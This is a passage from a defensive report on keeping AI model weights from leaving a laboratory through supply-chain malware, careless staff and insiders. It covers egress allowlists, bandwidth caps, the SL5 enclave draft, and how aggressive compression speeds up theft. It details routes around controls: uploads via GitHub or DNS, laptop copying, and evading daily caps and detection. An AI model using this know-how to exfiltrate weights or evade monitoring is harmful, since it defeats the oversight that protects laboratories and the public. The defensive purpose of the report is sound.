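If a job installs the poisoned LiteLLM anyway, a sandbox can leave the malware very few credentials to steal. Standing credentials are keys and passwords that stay valid and within a job's reach even when the job isn't using them. If the sandbox holds none, the March malware collects only harmless settings.

The malware can steal credentials without escaping the sandbox, so the choice between gVisor and a microVM matters little here. Deleting key files helps, but SOCRadar found that the malware also queried the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues credentials to the provider's own machines. The sandbox therefore has to block that service and withhold any token that can start new jobs. Malware with such a token could use the scheduler to start a privileged job outside the sandbox without exploiting a vulnerability.

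Most jobs need some credentials, if only to read their training data. These can be short-lived and narrow, such as a token that can read one dataset for one hour. If storage also accepts requests only from inside the cluster, a stolen token is useless on its own. LiteLLM began moving its publishing to short-lived credentials after March. In October the attacker got in through an experimental system for AI agents, which held an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner. Laboratories should therefore search for standing credentials everywhere, including in side projects not considered sensitive.

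Removing credentials does nothing for weights that a job already has open, and only egress controls can keep those in the cluster.

### Default-deny and the trouble with shared hosts

Default-deny would have stopped the March malware from sending anything to the imitation LiteLLM domain, because nobody would have approved that address. It would also have blocked the second address, from which the malware fetched more code. Each blocked attempt would have left a log entry, and a research job that tries to contact an unknown domain deserves immediate investigation.

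Malicious packages do use other routes. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a classification of hostile Python code, lists attackers' own domains, DNS lookups and the messaging services Slack, Discord and Telegram. The 2023 study of npm and PyPI found malware that sent its lookups through Google's public DNS service. Default-deny at the internet gateway blocks the attackers' domains but may leave DNS lookups open, and nobody logs those lookups in the illustrative cluster above.

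The malicious Trivy code could get past an allowlist that was working as designed. According to Datadog, the code first tried to send stolen credentials to a domain imitating that of Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. If that failed and the code had found a usable GitHub token, it created a public repository and uploaded the credentials there for the attackers to collect. The attackers used the same fallback a few days later against tools made by another security company, Checkmarx. Many organizations allow connections to GitHub because their programmers need it. At such an organization, an allowlist that blocked the imitation domain would still have let the code upload the credentials to GitHub.

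Approving GitHub's address lets jobs reach millions of accounts, and anyone can open another. The laboratory therefore cannot judge how far to trust the recipient, whereas it could judge a single testing company before approving that company's server. A gateway that reads only the destination's name can barely distinguish fetching a library from uploading a secret. Limiting the rule to the laboratory's own accounts would not be enough, because the Trivy malware used the victim's token and could create its public repository in the victim's own account. The laboratory would also have to forbid public repositories, or keep tokens that can create them away from jobs.

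Attackers can use a shared host to send instructions to malware as well as to receive stolen data. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found that the October malware read a file on GitHub every hour to learn the address of its current server, which required only permission to download. Default-deny would still have blocked the connection to that server, unless the attacker had put it on an approved host too.

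The safest option is to keep shared hosts off the allowlist for any job that can read the weights. An internal service can fetch outside code for these jobs, as a package mirror does, but attackers with a zero-day could then target that service. Researchers can publish their own code from a separate environment that has no access to the weights. If jobs must reach a shared host directly, a proxy can decrypt the traffic and check which account it is for. Cloud storage has the same weakness because one address may serve all of a provider's customers, so the rule there should allow only the laboratory's own storage areas.

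### Harm that never leaves the cluster

Egress controls do not stop hostile code from doing damage locally, and some malware is purely destructive. About 3 percent of the packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* were designed to exhaust a machine's resources, delete files or break other packages. Two days before the LiteLLM release, the TeamPCP campaign was also distributing a script that wiped machines whose settings suggested they were in Iran. The script installed a backdoor on other Kubernetes systems.

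On a research cluster, a subtler attacker could alter results. LiteLLM often sits between an evaluation program and the model under test, so a poisoned version could change the model's answers before they are scored, and a dangerous model might pass its safety tests. Hostile code in a training job could also damage checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, because the job needs write access to them. Hashes help detect changes made after a checkpoint is saved, and backups that jobs cannot overwrite limit the loss, but neither helps if the code corrupted the weights before the save. For important results, repeating the evaluation with separately built software that does not use the suspect package is a better check.

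The other local harm is that malware can spread to other jobs, which can also undermine the egress controls. Malware that starts in a tightly restricted job may reach one with broader permissions, such as a job in one of the illustrative cluster's two projects that can use the private link to a testing company. Preventing this requires job accounts that cannot start privileged work and network rules between jobs.

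### Mass campaigns and packages aimed at one laboratory

How well the controls perform depends heavily on whether the attacker wants thousands of victims or one.

| Control | Mass campaign | Package aimed at one laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Versions pinned by hash | Prevents infection until somebody picks a poisoned version | The same, but the attacker can wait for an update |
| Mirror with a delay of several days | Prevents most known attacks | Prevents little if the code lies dormant |
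| Sandbox without standing credentials | Prevents the theft of keys | Prevents the theft of keys, but not of weights open in the job |
| Default-deny without shared hosts | Prevents sending to the attacker's servers | Prevents direct sending, and delays a search for indirect routes until someone notices |
| Default-deny with a shared host approved | May only record the upload | Probably only records the upload |

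A mass campaign is hard to hide. It has to work on machines the attackers have never seen, and one of its thousands of victims is likely to notice it, which is why a delay is so effective. A laboratory with all of the first four controls should expect to prevent attacks like those on LiteLLM, including the October one, which had a valid signature.

A malicious package built to target one laboratory can stay inactive everywhere else, so nobody outside has a reason to report it. The laboratory's package mirror eventually serves it, and it may already be running in a job that has the model weights open. Default-deny egress is then the main defense, but it works well only if the allowlist contains no host where an outsider can have an account. If such a host remains, the risk depends on how quickly the weights can be sent there and whether anyone is watching the log during the transfer.

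## Careless staff and opportunistic insiders

Staff can move data out of a laboratory without malware, because their jobs already require them to handle it. Careless staff and opportunistic insiders both use this access, but only an insider who means to take something has a reason to look for another way when a control blocks them. A control that works well against mistakes can therefore still fail to prevent theft.

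### Accidental exposures

Microsoft's AI research team exposed 38 TB of private data while sharing open-source image-recognition models through a download link on GitHub. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, the link gave access to the whole storage account instead of just the models. Wiz found backups of two employees' workstations there, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link first appeared on GitHub on July 20, 2020, and Microsoft disabled it on June 24, 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

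Links of this kind grant access by themselves, so anyone who has one can use it without an account or password. The user's own computer generates the link and the storage service keeps no record of it, so the account still looked private to an administrator. This link also allowed changes, so an attacker could have planted hostile code in the models that outsiders were downloading.

Microsoft (2023) concluded that the mistake had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Its scanner had detected the link, but the finding was marked as a false positive.

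Neither default-deny egress rules nor a sandbox on a research cluster would have prevented this exposure, because anyone with the link could download files directly from cloud storage without going through the cluster. Wiz recommends keeping files meant for outsiders in a separate storage account. With that setup, the link would not have given access to private files.

Staff at AI companies have also leaked many keys that programs use to log in to services. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Of the companies on GitHub, 65 percent had leaked at least one secret that Wiz verified. One company's token gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a service that hosts model files. Employees of the same company had leaked keys to their experiment tracker, which exposed training data for many private models.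 Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies did not arrive or got no response.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI published a key that let anyone query private models for two months. According to BeyondMachines, there were about 60 private and fine-tuned models, some apparently unreleased. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked keys, warned the employee on March 2, 2025, but the key kept working until April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. KrebsOnSecurity also reported that in July 2025 a US government employee published another key, which opened more than four dozen xAI models. A laboratory's exposure therefore also depends on how outsiders handle the keys it gives them.

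| Exposure | What it opened | How long | Default-deny on the cluster | Sandbox on the cluster | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage link | 38 TB of private files | Almost 3 years | No effect | No effect | Separate storage for public files |
| Hugging Face token | About 1,000 private models | Not stated by Wiz | Useful only if it had kept the models off Hugging Face | No effect | Internal storage for unreleased models |
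| xAI employee's key | Queries to about 60 models | About 2 months after the first warning | No effect | No effect | Keys that work only from approved networks |

The Hugging Face token comes closest to a leak of weights, because it gave access to a place where companies keep model files. The xAI key was less serious in this respect, because it let outsiders query the models, which return answers rather than weights.

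These cases don't show how often careless staff expose the weights of a leading model. Wiz and GitGuardian both sell tools for finding leaked secrets, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. A verified key may also give access only to something trivial. But leaks are common enough that a laboratory should expect some of its own. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code changes during 2025, up 34 percent, and reports that AI-assisted changes leaked secrets at twice the usual rate. More than 64 percent of the leaked keys that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

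The short-lived tokens recommended above against malware also help here. Researchers often leak a key by writing it into code they later publish, and a token that lasts only an hour would probably expire before anyone found it.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. He copied the material into a different form on his company laptop, then uploaded it from Google's network. The department's announcement of the charges, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, describes this as a way to evade Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors transfers for confidential material.

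The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages in total and lists no model weights among the stolen secrets. During the same period, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and he later founded another.

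According to the indictment, Google limited the sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their work, logged file transfers to outside storage services, and compared the location of network logins with door-badge records. The logs later helped investigators reconstruct the uploads, but did not lead anyone to stop them at the time.

Google first noticed an upload from December 2, 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account. By December 8, a Google investigator had questioned him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files.

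On December 29 Google learned, from a tip according to The Wire China, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the uploads, 19 months after they began.

According to trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so he did it after signing the statement. Searching the older logs right after the interview, instead of three weeks later, might have given Google and the police a chance to act before the download, although the files had already been in his personal account for months.

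In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day (Miller, 2026). By October Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

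Ding does not fit neatly into either group, but he is a better example of an opportunistic insider than of a privileged one. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." Ding did keep it up for almost a year, and the indictment describes a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. But his access matters more than his persistence for judging controls. He took documents that his job allowed him to read, and the record of his uploads was still there when Google looked for it.

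### xAI's suit against a former engineer

xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed in August, describes a much faster theft, although it gives only one side of the dispute. The company alleges that its engineer Xuechen Li copied confidential files from his company laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025. Li had worked on training xAI's Grok models and had access across the company's technology. He resigned on July 28, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and his last day was August 1.

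xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. That was 17 days after the alleged copying and 10 days after Li had left. The company alleges that he renamed and compressed files and deleted logs and browser history to hide what he had done. It also says that he admitted this in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. If the account is accurate, the security software's records survived an attempt to erase the evidence.

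The complaint's account of the copying refers to "cutting-edge AI technologies" but does not specifically mention weights. xAI made more detailed allegations in a separate suit against OpenAI, which the law firm Beck Reed Riden has summarized. The company alleges that Li uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal iCloud and GitHub accounts, and that another former employee copied code for its computing clusters by AirDrop, Apple's wireless file sharing between nearby devices.

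In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time and did not let xAI amend it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The judge found that xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI, since asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling does not settle whether Li took the files.

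### The laptop as a route around cluster controls

As far as the court documents describe the route, the material left through a work laptop in both cases. Neither document describes a transfer out of a research cluster. Default-deny egress rules on the cluster would not have affected Ding's uploads, or Li's if xAI's account is right. A stronger sandbox would not have helped either, because neither man needed to break out of one.

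Cluster controls protect the weights only while the weights stay on the cluster. If a job cannot contact the internet but a researcher can copy its files to a laptop that can, the files can still leave through the laptop. Their protection then depends on the laptop's rules, which a different department often manages and which have to allow email, video calls and ordinary web browsing.

Default-deny is hard to apply strictly to such a machine, because even a short allowlist would probably include shared hosts such as GitHub, which Li allegedly used. Ding uploaded his files to a service run by Google, his own employer, which could hardly have blocked it for all its staff. Network egress controls can't stop AirDrop transfers, because the data passes directly between the two devices rather than through the company's network. Only software or settings on the laptop can block them.

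In the illustrative cluster, the full 2 TB of weights could reach a laptop in 4.4 hours. Many laptops can't store that much, which gives the largest models some protection. Smaller research models have much less protection. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 20 GB and would reach a laptop in under three minutes.

Documents are harder to protect than either. Even at a generous 1 MB per page, Ding's 2,000 pages would total 2 GB, or less than 6 MB a day over the period of the uploads. In the illustrative cluster, 400 researchers together copy 40 GB to their laptops on a normal day, an average of 100 MB each. A theft like Ding's would hardly change these figures. Limiting the size of transfers to laptops can therefore protect weights but does little for designs and source code.

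The average also suggests that most researchers could manage without copying weights to their laptops. They usually need only code, charts and short tables of results there. A laboratory can let them start jobs and inspect results through a remote session while the files stay on the cluster. It can then send these small outputs through one transfer service, which checks each file and logs who requested it. The accounts that run jobs could read the weights, but a researcher's personal login could not.

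This rule has to cover every copy of the weights, including fine-tuned versions, checkpoints from halfway through training and compressed versions for quick experiments. Very large collections of a model's answers need protection too, because someone could use them to train an imitation. If any of these can move freely to a development server or a partner's storage, the laboratory's controls have to work there.

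In the Microsoft exposure, data moved in the opposite direction. Backups of two employees' workstations had ended up in a storage account that the research team also used for publishing. The move left the files less protected, and the link then exposed them. A laboratory with a well-protected cluster could lose weights the same way, through a routine backup of a researcher's machine.

### How frustrated staff create new routes

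Inconvenient controls can also lead well-meaning staff to open the routes those controls were supposed to close. A researcher who waits an hour each morning for a dataset will be tempted to keep a copy nearby. One who needs a new approval for every destination may ask for an exception that covers all of them. If the approved way to share a file with a colleague fails before a deadline, someone may use a personal account because it takes only a minute.

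The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and the Microsoft link is one of the better examples. The original link expired on October 5, 2021, and the next day someone changed its expiry date to October 6, 2051. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz explains why, but whoever changed it may well have wanted to keep the public download from breaking again.

Microsoft now recommends that such links last an hour or less. That limit is sensible for private transfers but too short for public download links, which have to keep working. Staff given only that rule would probably look for a way around it. A permanent public storage area with nothing private in it lets them publish files without an exception to the rule.

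Removing access can also be inconvenient. According to Wiz, Microsoft's service had no way to cancel a single link of this type. An administrator had to replace the key for the whole account, which broke every other link signed with that key. The leaked credentials in GitGuardian's sample may have stayed valid for so long partly because replacing a key can interrupt whatever depends on it. But some owners may not have known about the leak, and the figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

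Staff who use personal services for innocent reasons also make theft harder to detect. Ding told Google's investigator that he had uploaded files to keep a record of his own work. The explanation was believable, though it left out most of what he had done. Where many employees keep work in personal accounts for convenience, an investigator will hear that explanation often, and it will usually be true. A similar upload stands out more if staff have good approved tools and rarely need their own.

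A laboratory can look for this effect by checking what blocked transfers and exception requests reveal about its own systems. If 40 people try to reach the same storage service in a week, the approved alternative is probably too slow or doesn't do what they need. Fixing that alternative may improve security more than another block would. The laboratory should also give every exception an owner, a narrow scope and an end date, and ask the owner before that date whether the work still needs it. If an exception expires without warning, staff may restore access with the kind of fix that produced Microsoft's 30-year link.

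### How well the controls work against mistakes

Default-deny egress rules and sandboxes protect against mistakes that careless staff make inside jobs. A script's upload to the wrong address fails unless someone has approved that address, and so does a program's attempt to send diagnostic files to its developer. The person who made the mistake has no reason to look for another route, so even a simple block can be enough. However, the block may not be in place, as with the evaluation environments that were online by mistake.

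Most of the documented exposures above happened outside the cluster, in cloud storage and on GitHub. Preventing them requires limiting who can create public links, issuing short-lived keys that work only from approved networks, and storing public files separately. For a laboratory that already has default-deny egress rules on its cluster, these measures are likely to prevent more accidental leaks than a stricter allowlist.

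Scanning for leaked keys is a useful second layer, but only if someone acts on the results. Microsoft's scanner had detected the dangerous link, and GitGuardian had warned the xAI employee about two months before the key stopped working. Warnings should therefore go both to the person who leaked the key and to a team that can revoke it immediately. That team should revoke any publicly exposed key before investigating the leak.

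Visible logging does little to deter carelessness, because people who make mistakes don't think they have anything to hide. A specific warning at the right moment is more useful. Someone creating a link might reconsider if warned that it would give anyone access to 38 TB of files until 2051. Such warnings have to be rare, though, or staff will learn to click through them.

### How well the controls work against opportunistic insiders

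Cluster controls can stop an opportunistic insider from stealing weights if ordinary accounts cannot copy them to a less guarded machine, such as a laptop. The insider would then have to exploit a flaw in the sandbox, use a colleague's credentials or change the cluster's rules. Most people who act on impulse, or shortly before leaving for another job, are unlikely to go that far. If ordinary accounts can copy weights to a laptop, the controls prevent very little, and the laboratory depends on its monitoring of laptops.

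The two court cases suggest that such monitoring is often too slow to stop a theft. Google questioned Ding within six days of his December upload but took 19 months to discover his first uploads. By its own account, xAI took 17 days. The 19-month and 17-day delays are both far longer than the 4.4 hours the weights would need to reach a laptop in the illustrative cluster. OpenAI aims to pause suspicious work by its AI models within an hour, and a laboratory would need to respond about as quickly to suspicious work by its staff for monitoring to stop a transfer of this kind.

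Logging may still deter people who know about it. Court cases are poor evidence on whether it does, because anyone it deterred never appears in one. The cases do suggest that logging can change how a determined person behaves without dissuading them. Ding disguised his files, and Li allegedly deleted records. Ding even downloaded the stolen material after an investigator had questioned him, but before Google found the earlier uploads.

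Logging has a good chance of deterring staff only if they know that the laboratory records large transfers under their names and see it ask promptly about unusual ones. A friendly call the same afternoon is probably a stronger deterrent than the possibility of prosecution years later. It is also fairer to people with a good reason for the transfer, who can explain while they still remember it. But the laboratory needs to keep the details of its detection rules private, because publishing them would help people stay just below the limits. None of this works against insiders who can change the logs, whom a later section covers.

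Deterrence is weakest when someone has already decided to leave. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing before he resigned, and Li allegedly copied the files three days before giving notice. A laboratory should therefore review an employee's recent file transfers on the day they resign, and search further back if it finds anything suspicious. Li's last day came four days after he resigned, so such a review could have found the alleged upload while he was still employed and before he signed the company's exit statement, although the files would already have been outside the company's control.

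## Limiting how much data can leave

A cap on outbound data limits theft even when the thief uses an allowlisted destination or nobody monitoring the traffic can tell the theft from ordinary work, because the cap only counts bytes. Once the day's allowance is used up, nothing more can leave that day, whether the sender is a malicious package, a researcher about to change jobs or an intelligence service. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if a data center lets out only 10 GB, a thief cannot take more than 10 GB of anything. This holds as long as the thief cannot raise the cap.

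The cap suits weights because they are large and because part of a model is usually worth far less than the whole. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish thefts by speed. A fast theft ends before anyone can react. One that lasts days or weeks gives defenders time to find it, and one that lasts months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. A cap is meant to turn fast thefts into slow ones. Stretching a theft over months or years helps less if the laboratory is guarding the model because it is dangerous, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after newer models have overtaken it commercially.

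### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

The best-known use of this idea at an AI company is the "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls that Anthropic announced in May 2025 alongside its Claude Opus 4 model. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls at the time and described many as established practice elsewhere, but it called the bandwidth controls "more unique" and experimental.

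Anthropic gave three reasons for limiting how much data could leave. The first was the data-flow map mentioned earlier, which also helped the company detect and respond to attacks. The second was that it expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected. The third was that the controls would prepare it to move weights to an air-gapped network if necessary. In the same document, Anthropic said it still had to reduce, among other things, exceptions to its security controls and ways around them.

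Later documents reveal little about how far Anthropic has lowered the limits. In February 2026 the company wrote that they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable," which is a weaker claim than the 2025 goal. Its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview repeats the description word for word. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's next report, bandwidth limits were still among ten listed controls, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six without identifying which ones. None of these accounts gives a figure for the cap, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. In the February and April documents, Anthropic also excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-days from the threats its protections are meant to withstand.

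### The physical limit in the SL5 Standard

A software cap on outgoing data works only while the owner controls the software. In its 2024 security levels, RAND calls for hardware-enforced output limits from SL4 upward, because at that level it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points.

The draft SL5 Standard makes the hardware limit central. It places the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves," isolated areas inside a larger air-gapped network, and requires a physical limit on the data flowing out of each one. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to hold even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attempt. They leave each organization to set the limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

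The draft states that the limit assumes the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it calls for other controls where this is false. It also suggests ways to keep the assumption true. Systems that need large volumes of data can sit inside the enclave, so their traffic never reaches the boundary. The enclave can also shrink its results before releasing them, for example by removing a model's written reasoning and sending only the answer, or by combining thousands of measurements into a summary. The draft also suggests that a protected model could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

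Training one model across several sites is awkward when larger transfers must be carried on physical media, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. According to the draft, daily exchanges on physical media are a speculative solution, and such training may prove infeasible.

### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model of a slow theft. It has two steps:

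- Days needed = size of the weights after compression ÷ bytes per day the thief can use
- Chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − *p*)^days, where *p* is the chance that defenders detect the theft on any one day

In the illustrative cluster, the weights take up 2 TB, and 1 TB of data leaves on a normal day. Suppose *p* is 5 percent and the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, to 125 GB.

| Daily cap | Share the thief uses | Size of the stolen file | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
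|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | A tenth | 2 TB | 20 | 36% |
| 1 TB | A tenth | 125 GB | 1.25 | 94% |
| 10 GB | A tenth | 2 TB | 2,000 | Practically zero |
| 10 GB | A tenth | 125 GB | 125 | 0.2% |
| 10 GB | All of it | 125 GB | 12.5 | 53% |

A cap equal to normal traffic achieves little. The thief finishes in just over a day, so even if defenders had a 50 percent chance of catching the theft each day, it would succeed 42 percent of the time. The 10 GB cap works much better, provided the thief takes only a tenth of that amount.

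The last row probably overstates the thief's chances. If a thief used the whole allowance, the researchers' own transfers would start to fail, and some researchers would complain. If that raised the daily chance of detection to 50 percent, the thief's chance of success over 12.5 days would fall to about 0.02 percent. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, since it keeps *p* fixed however much the thief sends.

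A more serious problem is that the formula treats each day as an independent chance to catch the thief, which can overstate the odds of detection. Monitoring that misses a transfer on Monday will often miss an identical one on Tuesday for the same reason. If 5 percent is really the chance that the monitoring can recognize this kind of theft at all, the thief has a 95 percent chance of success however long the theft takes. Slowing the theft helps the defender only if something changes in the meantime, such as an analyst looking at a different log or the team running a new test.

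The value of *p* is a guess, and no laboratory has published a measured one. Brown and colleagues chose 0.1 percent a day because they expected attackers to keep their activity quiet enough to keep *p* low. At that value, a thief who needs 125 days under the 10 GB cap has an 88 percent chance of finishing instead of 0.2 percent. Dummy transfers like those described earlier for testing routes are probably the best way to estimate *p*.

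A laboratory can also start with the risk it will accept and calculate the cap. If *p* is 5 percent, a theft must take about 90 days for the thief's chance of success to fall to 1 percent. For a 125 GB file, that requires a cap of about 1.4 GB a day, assuming the thief uses the entire allowance. The illustrative cluster sends out roughly 700 times as much, so its staff could not impose the cap without making other changes.

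### How far a thief can compress weights

Laboratories already compress weights to make models cheaper to run, usually by storing each number with fewer bits. Brown and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at about fourfold compression, because the compressed model still has to answer quickly. A thief doesn't have this constraint, because the stolen file can be unusable when it arrives as long as further training on the thief's own machines can repair it.

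The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on a billion tokens, or word fragments, about 0.01 percent as many as were used to train the original. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model that started from random weights and got the same training scored 25.6 percent, about as well as guessing, so nearly all of the original model's knowledge had survived in the compressed file.

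Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The exam score also makes the result look somewhat better than it is. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's prediction error rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, which means it gave the correct next token about a third less probability. When they compressed the model further, to 0.58 bits per parameter, the exam score dropped to 48.4.

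A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fared worse. It scored 70.5 percent before compression and 48.5 percent after compression to about 1.5 bits per parameter. At 3 bits it scored 65.5 percent, no better than an existing method. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model had, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or whether this one needed more repair training.

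The higher figures in the paper are extrapolations. Its 160-fold estimate is for Llama-3-70B. The researchers found that the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter, but they didn't run full evaluations of the resulting model. The small numerical errors suggest that the model might still work but don't prove it. If the estimate held for the illustrative cluster's model, the weights would shrink to 12.5 GB, and a thief using the whole 10 GB daily cap would need 30 hours to take them.

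For planning, a 16-fold reduction seems a reasonable assumption, with some margin for better methods. Weights already stored at 8 bits per parameter shrink only sevenfold when compressed to 1.15 bits, so it is safer to estimate the compressed size from the parameter count than from the file size. At roughly one bit each, a trillion parameters take up about 125 GB, whatever format the laboratory uses.

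Compression also changes the route inventory. Name lookups in the illustrative cluster would need six months to carry the full weights but under 12 days to carry a compressed 125 GB copy. At their maximum rate of 1 Mbit/s, they could carry 10.8 GB a day, so leaving them out of the inventory would more than double the amount that could leave under a 10 GB daily cap. A transfer to a researcher's laptop would take 17 minutes instead of 4.4 hours, and a 125 GB file fits on most laptops, so the largest models would no longer be protected by their size on that route.

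Compressing a large model takes a lot of computing, and Brown and colleagues note that defenders might detect the work. Detection is more likely on a server that only answers users' questions than on a research cluster, where compression is a normal research topic and a compression job would hardly stand out.

The same researchers tried three defenses that alter the weights. Extra training that makes weights harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 percent. They also tried continually rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but found that an attacker could largely undo this. They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that identifies when and where a copy was taken but doesn't prevent the theft. It takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer. The watermark survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million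 tokens, but repairing a heavily compressed model took them a billion, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

### Shrinking legitimate output

Compression can also help defenders. If researchers' output takes fewer bytes, the laboratory can lower the cap without blocking their work. Language models can compress text well because they predict it well. When the sender and receiver share a model, the sender only has to transmit the information that the model's predictions don't supply.

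Rinberg and colleagues measured how much this shrinks conversations between people and chatbots. A general-purpose model compressed the text to 18 percent of its original size with no loss. Adding small adapters trained for topics such as programming or fiction halved that to 9 percent. Solutions to competition mathematics problems shrank to between 3 and 4 percent when the model was asked to rewrite them briefly before compression, though the receiver then gets different wording.

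Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model inside answers them, so only ten bits leave, and the small model revises its draft. The protocol corrected 23 to 72 percent of the small model's failures on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, counting only problems that a stronger model could solve. The researchers propose letting the most capable model communicate with the outside only in this way.

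These results overstate what ten bits can carry. The large model had the correct solution when it answered the questions, which it would not have in real use. Much of the improvement also came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 19 percent of its failures by answering its own questions, compared with 23 percent with the large model's help. The benchmarks all had checkable answers, so the method's value for open-ended research is unknown.

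Compressing messages with a shared model is also difficult in practice, because both ends have to get exactly the same output from the model, and small numerical differences between machines can make a message unreadable. For a research cluster, the SL5 draft's simpler suggestion of summarizing results inside the boundary is likely to reduce outgoing data more, because much of what leaves the cluster isn't text.

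### Why research clusters are harder to cap

An inference server runs a finished model for users. It only receives prompts and returns outputs in a fixed format, and its operator can estimate the total traffic from the number of users. Brown and colleagues argue that this regularity makes anomalies easier to find, although demand still varies enough to hide some.

The operator can also check that the output is genuine. Rinberg and colleagues rerun a sample of a server's work on a separate, trusted machine, using the same random seed, and look for words that the model was unlikely to have chosen. A thief who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers has to change some of the words. With this check on a 30-billion-parameter model, a thief could hide data in less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about a day to more than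 200 days.

No equivalent check exists for most of what a research cluster sends out. Its output includes plots, datasets, program logs, recordings of a model's internal activity and training checkpoints, and new projects will add other kinds. The defender can't rerun every experiment to check that each file is what it should be. The laboratory also has to move the weights of each finished model to the servers that will run it, and that single legitimate transfer is far larger than any useful cap. It therefore needs a separate route with its own approvals. If staff instead raised the general cap for each transfer, a thief could wait for the next increase and send stolen data out then.

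The amount also varies from day to day, so a cap high enough for the busiest days gives little protection on other days. Suppose the illustrative laboratory sets its cap at 1.5 TB so that work can continue on busy days. On a normal day, 500 GB of that goes unused, and a thief could send the compressed weights in six hours without slowing anyone down.

A small limit for each researcher doesn't solve the problem either. If 400 researchers can each send out 10 GB a day, the total is 4 TB a day, twice the size of the uncompressed weights. An attacker who controls many accounts or machines can take a small part of the model through each. The limit has to apply to the total amount of data that leaves, across every route.

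A better approach is to move the boundary so that less traffic crosses it. The figures below show how this might work in the illustrative cluster.

| Change | Outbound data per day afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 GB |
| Bring cloud storage and the experiment tracker inside the boundary | 300 GB |
| Have the outside testing company work inside it | 100 GB |
| Give researchers remote sessions instead of copies on laptops | About 60 GB |
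| Publish code from a separate environment | About 50 GB |
| Summarize or compress the remaining internet traffic fivefold | About 10 GB |

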